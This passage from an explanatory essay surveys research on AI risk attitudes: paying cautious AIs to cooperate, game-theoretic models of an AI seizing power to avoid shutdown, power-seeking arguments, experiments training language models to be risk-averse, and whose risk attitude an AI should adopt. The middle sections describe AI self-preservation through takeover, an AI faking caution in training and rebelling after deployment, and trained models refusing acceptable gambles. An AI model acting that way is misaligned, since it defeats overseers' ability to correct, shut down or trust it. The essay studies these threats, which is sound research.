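The AI may also disobey instructions that make a catastrophe more likely. If it is 90% confident of receiving and spending its payment in a catastrophe, it will tolerate instructions that multiply the risk by about 10. It must be 99.9% confident to tolerate instructions that multiply the risk by 1,000. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem when the initial risk is tiny. They advise against giving a CARA agent the sole goal of maximizing human welfare, because it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

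A related worry is that an AI might seize power to make the future more predictable. If the AI spends its salary on paperclips, its actions will affect which people are born and what they do, so the eventual number of paperclips is very uncertain. Taking over might remove that uncertainty. Thornley and MacAskill show that the uncertainty hardly changes the payment needed to make the AI cooperate, provided it is the same after cooperation as after a failed takeover. In an example where a takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, such uncertainty, however large, raises the necessary payment from 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18.

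That assumption is important. If Y is the random change in the number of paperclips, its effect on a CARA agent depends on the expected value of e^(−αY). If this value is more than about 2% higher after cooperation than after a failed takeover, and the uncertainty is large enough, no payment will get an AI to cooperate when it is only 51% confident of being paid. When it is 99% confident, the value would have to be about 50 times higher to rule out every payment. As with catastrophes, making the AI more confident of payment protects people much better than offering it more money.

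### Would an AI want power in the first place?

So far the AI gained from control because it could use more resources. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives it a different motive, which is to avoid being shut down. The AI earns one unit of reward per step, with a discount factor of γ. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can end this risk by taking over at a one-time cost of C. The two policies are worth

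- Cooperate: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).
- Take over: γ/(1 − γ) − C.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a shutdown probability of p = 0.01 at each step, cooperating is worth 50.25 to the AI and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is the utility it loses by taking over. The AI therefore takes over if C is below 48.75. A more impatient AI, with γ = 0.5, cooperates even if C = 0 and it has a 50% chance of being shut down at each step.

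Takeover always succeeds in this model, so attitudes to risk make no difference. If takeover could fail and failure meant shutdown, the patient AI would need a chance of success above 50.25/99, or about 51%, even if the attempt had no other downside. Giving the AI an extra unit of reward per step, which it would lose if it rebelled, would also be enough to remove its incentive to seize power.

Saklakov also proves that there is no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by taking over, because people who foresee this will shut it down first. Saklakov argues that AIs with unintended goals will typically have nothing to lose, relying on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that an optimal agent avoids shutdown under most reward functions.

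Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems are not enough to show that AI agents would try to disempower humanity permanently. Power can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without being willing to go as far as permanent disempowerment. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that GPT-4o, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to give everyone tumors for research.

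The bank example shows a gap in the argument, but the model's answer is weak evidence because an AI may say the right thing about an imaginary case and act differently when it has a real opportunity. Thorstad's criticism also leaves open how often AIs will have goals that outweigh any concern for people.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models expected utility maximizers with unknown goals by generating their utility functions at random. The model has finitely many outcomes, so utility is bounded. He finds that power is useful for most of these goals, but that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. The prediction that agents will seek power is more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to choose any outcome is at least as good as every alternative,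 whatever the agent's goals.

For example, suppose each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and there are so many outcomes that the best is close to 1. Cooperating leads to one outcome, a failed takeover to another, and a successful takeover to the best one. Attempting a takeover that succeeds with probability s is then better than cooperating for a fraction (1 + s)/2 of possible goals, which is 75% if s is 50% and 95% if s is 90%. Thornley and MacAskill propose to avoid this result by making the outcome of cooperation almost as good for the AI as the best one.

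### Training AIs to be cautious

One way to make an AI risk-averse is to offer it choices between real gambles and reward the choices a CARA agent would make. Thornley and MacAskill also propose paying the AI during its ordinary training, with payments set so that each unit of reward adds the same amount of CARA utility. If each unit adds 0.1 and α = 0.01, the AI receives $10.54 for the first unit, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. A tenth unit would bring its utility to the upper bound, which no finite payment can do, so trainers must cap the total.

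Any policy that earns more reward on average then also has a higher expected utility of money, so an AI that cares only about reward will behave the same in training as one that cares about money in the intended way. Neither method guarantees that the AI will stay cautious when it has a chance to take over the world, a situation nobody can safely include in training.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The safe option was the one a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose.

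| Training | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of cautious choices | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. It is impressive that training on such small prizes had any effect at these stakes. But if its choices were independent, a model that makes the safe choice 70% of the time would have less than a 3% chance of making it ten times in a row. Zhang and colleagues agree that the models' behavior is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe.

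In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach caution as part of a model's character. They wrote a "constitution" of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the CARA formula. One copy of the model, the teacher, had this text in its prompt. A second copy, without the text, was trained to respond as the teacher would to 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20% raise. None of these dilemmas was presented as a menu of gambles, the format used in the test.

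The table shows how often each model made the safe choice, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes:

| Model | Before training | After training | With the constitution in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

All four models could play the cautious character when prompted, but only the Gemma models retained most of that behavior without the prompt. These are the best results from twelve versions of the constitution. Depending on the wording, Gemma-4-31B's score at astronomical stakes ranged from 38% to 97%. Describing the model's character worked better than giving it rules for particular situations.

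The 91% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model seems to have learned to avoid risk in general rather than the intended degree of caution. Dhoot and colleagues gave the same model 64 gambles that were just good enough for a CARA agent with α = 0.01 to accept, and it refused all of them. When it could decide how much of a budget to risk, it typically risked nothing, and it answered without calculating anything. On a test where an overly cautious agent would choose the equivalent of stealing a small sum, its rate of correct choices fell from 82% to 62%.

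The Qwen models showed almost the reverse pattern. When the researchers changed the format, for example by putting the decision inside a larger task, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. With Gemma, some of those methods did better than character training in the new formats. The best method therefore depends on both the model and how the choice is presented.

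Character training barely changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and only modestly changed their scores on measures of power-seeking. But all four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. For Qwen3.8-27B, this preference rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on the constitution.

Impatience could be useful because it makes takeover less attractive in Saklakov's model. But it would also make it harder to pay AIs for alignment research, since people may need years to judge the work. Under Thornley and MacAskill's assumptions, which include a 10% annual discount rate, a five-year delay raises the necessary payment from $394 to about $633. At a 50% discount rate, the payment would be almost $3,000.

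Both experiments used fairly small models and imaginary money, and Thornley co-authored both. Neither tested what would happen if an AI had a reason to fake caution. An AI that wanted vast resources might choose cautiously throughout training so that developers would deploy it, and then rebel. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this could happen, but they hope AIs will learn caution before they can form such a plan. They point to an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This suggests the behavior can be taught quickly, but later training could still change it.

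## Whose attitude to risk should an AI adopt?

An AI that is cautious with its own money must still decide how much risk to take on other people's behalf. It may have to invest a user's savings, choose a route for a passenger or send ambulances to accidents. Its attitude to risk in these choices currently seems to be largely a side effect of training.

### What current models do

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Nearly all the bids were finite, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers. Although these bids look like ordinary caution, at least 25 of the 28 models bid in line with the expected value when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, giving it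 an expected value of exactly $21. Many models therefore bid more for the short game than for the full one, although the short game never pays more.

A model's attitude to risk also depends on its type. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent would. Conversational models often changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or described gains as losses. Neither group chose much like the people did. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so it is better evidence of a difference between the two groups than of either group's general attitude.

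Safety training can make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng tested 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025) and found attitudes to risk ranging from very cautious to risk-seeking. They then trained five models on fewer than 200 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk.

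The largest changes were in a small Mistral model. Given $10 to invest, it put an average of $5.65 into a risky asset before the training and $1.05 afterwards. The trained model invested nothing whether the researchers told it to be risk-loving or risk-neutral. This suggests that the training had partly stopped it from responding to the question, rather than giving it a particular attitude to risk.

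Developers can deliberately set a model's attitude to risk, though deciding which attitude to aim for is harder. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that instructions made small open models bolder or more cautious, but only roughly. Further training on sample choices was more reliable.

### Proxy or tool?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models of the relationship between an AI and its user. A proxy represents the user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developers chose because it tends to produce good results.

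In one example, Nate and Kate both like a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The popular restaurant doesn't take reservations, and they have a 50% chance of getting in. Nate would take the chance, while Kate would book the mediocre restaurant. A proxy would choose what each of them would choose, but a risk-neutral tool would send both to the popular restaurant.

The case for a proxy is strongest if people care about the risks themselves as well as the results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's pension and wins. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a means to having more money, but the adviser has harmed them if they also care about not being exposed to such risks. A proxy is also attractive when an AI writes or negotiates in a user's name, because other people will take its choices to be the user's.

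The case for a tool is that users may be bad at getting what they want. Someone who always chooses the safe investment will probably retire with much less money than they could have. Developers may also have to refuse to build in some attitudes to risk, since a self-driving car shouldn't speed just because its passenger would.

Intermediate options include having an AI copy its user's attitude to risk within limits, or letting users choose from a menu, as they already do with pension funds. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an example from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Most people can understand a choice like this without knowing any decision theory.

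A proxy needs to know its user's attitude to risk, but this is difficult to measure. The obvious method is to offer people hypothetical gambles and fit a theory to their answers. But different versions of this method give different results for the same person, and the answers predict real choices poorly. Someone who buys both insurance and lottery tickets may not have a single general attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that asking people how willing they are to take risks is more reliable, though less precise, and suggest starting by sorting users into broad categories. This is sensible, but an AI that knows only that its user is "fairly cautious" is closer to a tool the user picks from a menu than to a true proxy.

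### One user or a million

Even if developers could measure each user's attitude to risk perfectly, that attitude might be the wrong one for an AI to copy. Thoma asks whether an AI acts for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice or for the designers and regulators who control many such choices at once. She calls this the moral proxy problem.

In one of her cases, a rescue service can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faces this choice once may reasonably save the one. But a designer who programs the AI for a hundred independent rescues can expect to save 150 people by always taking the risk, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer than 100.

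The designer can reach this conclusion even if they are as cautious as the coordinator. Suppose both have Rhoda's risk function, r(p) = p², and value every life equally. The table shows how high the chance of saving three people must be before each would choose the risky option.

| Independent rescues decided together | Chance must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% |
| 100 | 36.0% |
| 10,000 | 33.6% |
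| 1,000,000 | 33.4% |

A risk-neutral agent would require a chance above 33.3%. A designer responsible for a million rescues is therefore almost risk-neutral about each one. If the chance is 50%, an AI programmed to copy a cautious coordinator would save about 500,000 fewer lives over a million rescues.

As with Samuelson's hundred bets, the rescues have to be independent, which is doubtful when every copy of an AI runs the same software. Suppose the designer thinks the success rate is the same in every rescue and equally likely to be 60% or 20%. The average chance is 40%, well above the threshold in the last row. But a million risky rescues would save either 1.8 million people or 600,000. Rhoda values this at 600,000 + 0.25 × 1,200,000 = 900,000 lives, so she would rather save one million for certain. A cautious designer should become risk-neutral only about risks that vary independently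 from case to case.

It also matters who bears the losses. If a million users each take an even chance of $100 instead of a sure $40, they gain about $10 million in total, but about half of them get nothing. The larger total doesn't help these people unless the winners share their money. The designer's perspective therefore seems more appropriate for ambulances than for personal savings.

Thoma thinks that both answers have drawbacks. Copying individuals' attitudes to risk almost certainly leads to worse results overall, while adopting the designer's perspective gives companies or governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves. It may also be unfair to hold a user responsible for a choice that only makes sense as one of a million similar choices.

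### Should the default be caution?

An AI will often have to choose for someone whose attitude to risk it doesn't know. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, imagines an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse. Ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance the ice.

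Her rule is to use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless you know the person's own attitude, in which case you should follow that. Learning that most people would choose heat would not change this. Majority preference does matter for tastes, so if you are buying someone ice cream and don't know which flavor they like, it makes sense to choose the most popular one.

The shoulder example is persuasive, but Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts the harm of exposing people to losses and not the harm of depriving them of gains. An investor whose AI was too cautious can also complain, and anyone who assumes that this complaint matters less is already being risk-averse.

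A simple example supports them. Suppose an AI must choose between a sure $30 and a coin toss for $100 on behalf of a user who may be risk-neutral or may be like Rhoda. Utility is proportional to money, so the toss is worth $50 to a risk-neutral user and $25 to Rhoda. Taking the $30 would cost a risk-neutral user $20 by their own standards, whereas choosing the toss would cost Rhoda only $5. Under Buchak's rule, the AI should still take the $30. Her defenders could reply that imposing an unwanted risk is worse than withholding a wanted one, but this is much less obvious for a small investment than for an injured shoulder. The AI could also ask the user when the stakes allow it.

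Buchak also applies her rule to whole societies. She imagines people choosing how to distribute goods from behind a veil of ignorance, where each has an equal chance of being anyone and nobody knows their own attitude to risk. If they choose cautiously, they give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

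### Choosing for a group

An AI that serves several people can face a conflict even if it knows all their attitudes. Suppose it manages money for Rhoda and her risk-neutral friend Max, and the results of two plans depend on the same coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Rhoda $40, Max $100 | Rhoda $40, Max $0 |
| Plan 2 | Rhoda $101, Max $41 | Rhoda $1, Max $41 |

Rhoda values plan 1 at $40 and plan 2 at $26. Max values them at $50 and $41. Both prefer plan 1, because it gives Rhoda the safe option and Max the gamble. But however the coin lands, whoever ends up richer has $1 more under plan 2 than under plan 1, and so does whoever ends up poorer. If the AI cares about both people equally and judges only the final results, it will choose plan 2 against the wishes of both.

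It violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that a group should choose an option if everyone affected prefers it before the uncertainty is resolved. Simon Blessenohl proved in 2020 that when people who maximize risk-weighted expected utility (REU) have different attitudes to risk, this principle conflicts with quite weak conditions on how a group should choose. In Rhoda and Max's case, it seems better to respect their preferences, since each gets the kind of risk they want.

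One might hope that the problem disappears when everyone has the same attitude. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that it doesn't. Cat and Dan both share Rhoda's attitude, and the numbers are units of welfare:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C | Cat 20, Dan 20 | Cat 50, Dan 10 |
| Plan D | Cat 20, Dan 15 | Cat 60, Dan 20 |

With two equally likely outcomes, Rhoda gives the worse one three quarters of the weight. A similar rule for the group gives the worse-off person three quarters of the weight in each outcome, and then gives the worse outcome three quarters of the weight overall:

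- Plan C scores 20 on heads and 20 on tails, so it is worth 20.
- Plan D scores 16.25 on heads and 30 on tails, so it is worth about 19.7.

The group rule chooses C, but Cat and Dan both prefer D. Cat values C at 27.5 and D at 30, and Dan values C at 12.5 and D at 16.25. D also stochastically dominates C for each of them, so they would prefer it on almost any theory of risk. The group rule rejects D because the group's score varies more under D, although neither person faces a worse gamble.

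The AI could instead calculate what each plan is worth to each person and then give extra weight to whoever has the worse prospects. This respects unanimous preferences, but Nebel shows that it can choose a plan that leads to a worse distribution however the coin lands. A third method, which he thinks fits Buchak's argument best, treats being Cat or Dan on heads or tails as four equally likely outcomes for one person behind the veil. This method can violate unanimous preferences, and it can also choose a plan that leads to a worse distribution on both heads and tails. Nebel concludes that these problems undermine Buchak's argument from the veil of ignorance, but he doesn't claim to have refuted REU theory.

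Maximizing expected total welfare avoids the conflict only if the people are risk-neutral about their own welfare. Suppose one plan gives Cat and Dan 3 units each, while another uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 8 units and which gets nothing. The second plan has the higher total, but if Cat and Dan are cautious enough, both prefer the first. An AI that serves cautious people must therefore sometimes either overrule them all or accept a lower total.

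### Choosing for humanity

The stakes are highest when an AI's choice could affect everyone who will ever live. Pettigrew argues that caution on behalf of others might then favor hastening human extinction over preventing it, because a long future could contain more misery than happiness.

For example, let extinction have a utility of 0, a long happy future 100 and a long miserable one −100. If humanity survives, the future has a 70% chance of being happy. Survival then has an expected utility of 40, but Rhoda values it at −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, so she would prefer certain extinction.

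Real choices would only change the probability of extinction, and this can reverse Rhoda's preference. If the chance of extinction is 10%, lowering it to 9% raises the value she gives to the future from about −7.0 to −6.6, so she would support the reduction even though she prefers certain extinction to certain survival. This is possible because REU theory violates Betweenness, so a mixture can be worse than both of its parts. But if the miserable future has a utility of −210, Rhoda would rather raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 11%, while an expected utility maximizer would still want humanity to survive.

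The argument therefore depends on how likely and how bad a miserable future would be, and nobody knows either precisely. The argument is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a powerful AI to be as cautious as reasonable on everyone's behalf. Buchak's rule of following people's own risk attitudes when we know them might help, since most people alive today would presumably refuse to risk extinction to avoid a bad future. But the people who would live in that future can't tell the AI which risks they would accept.
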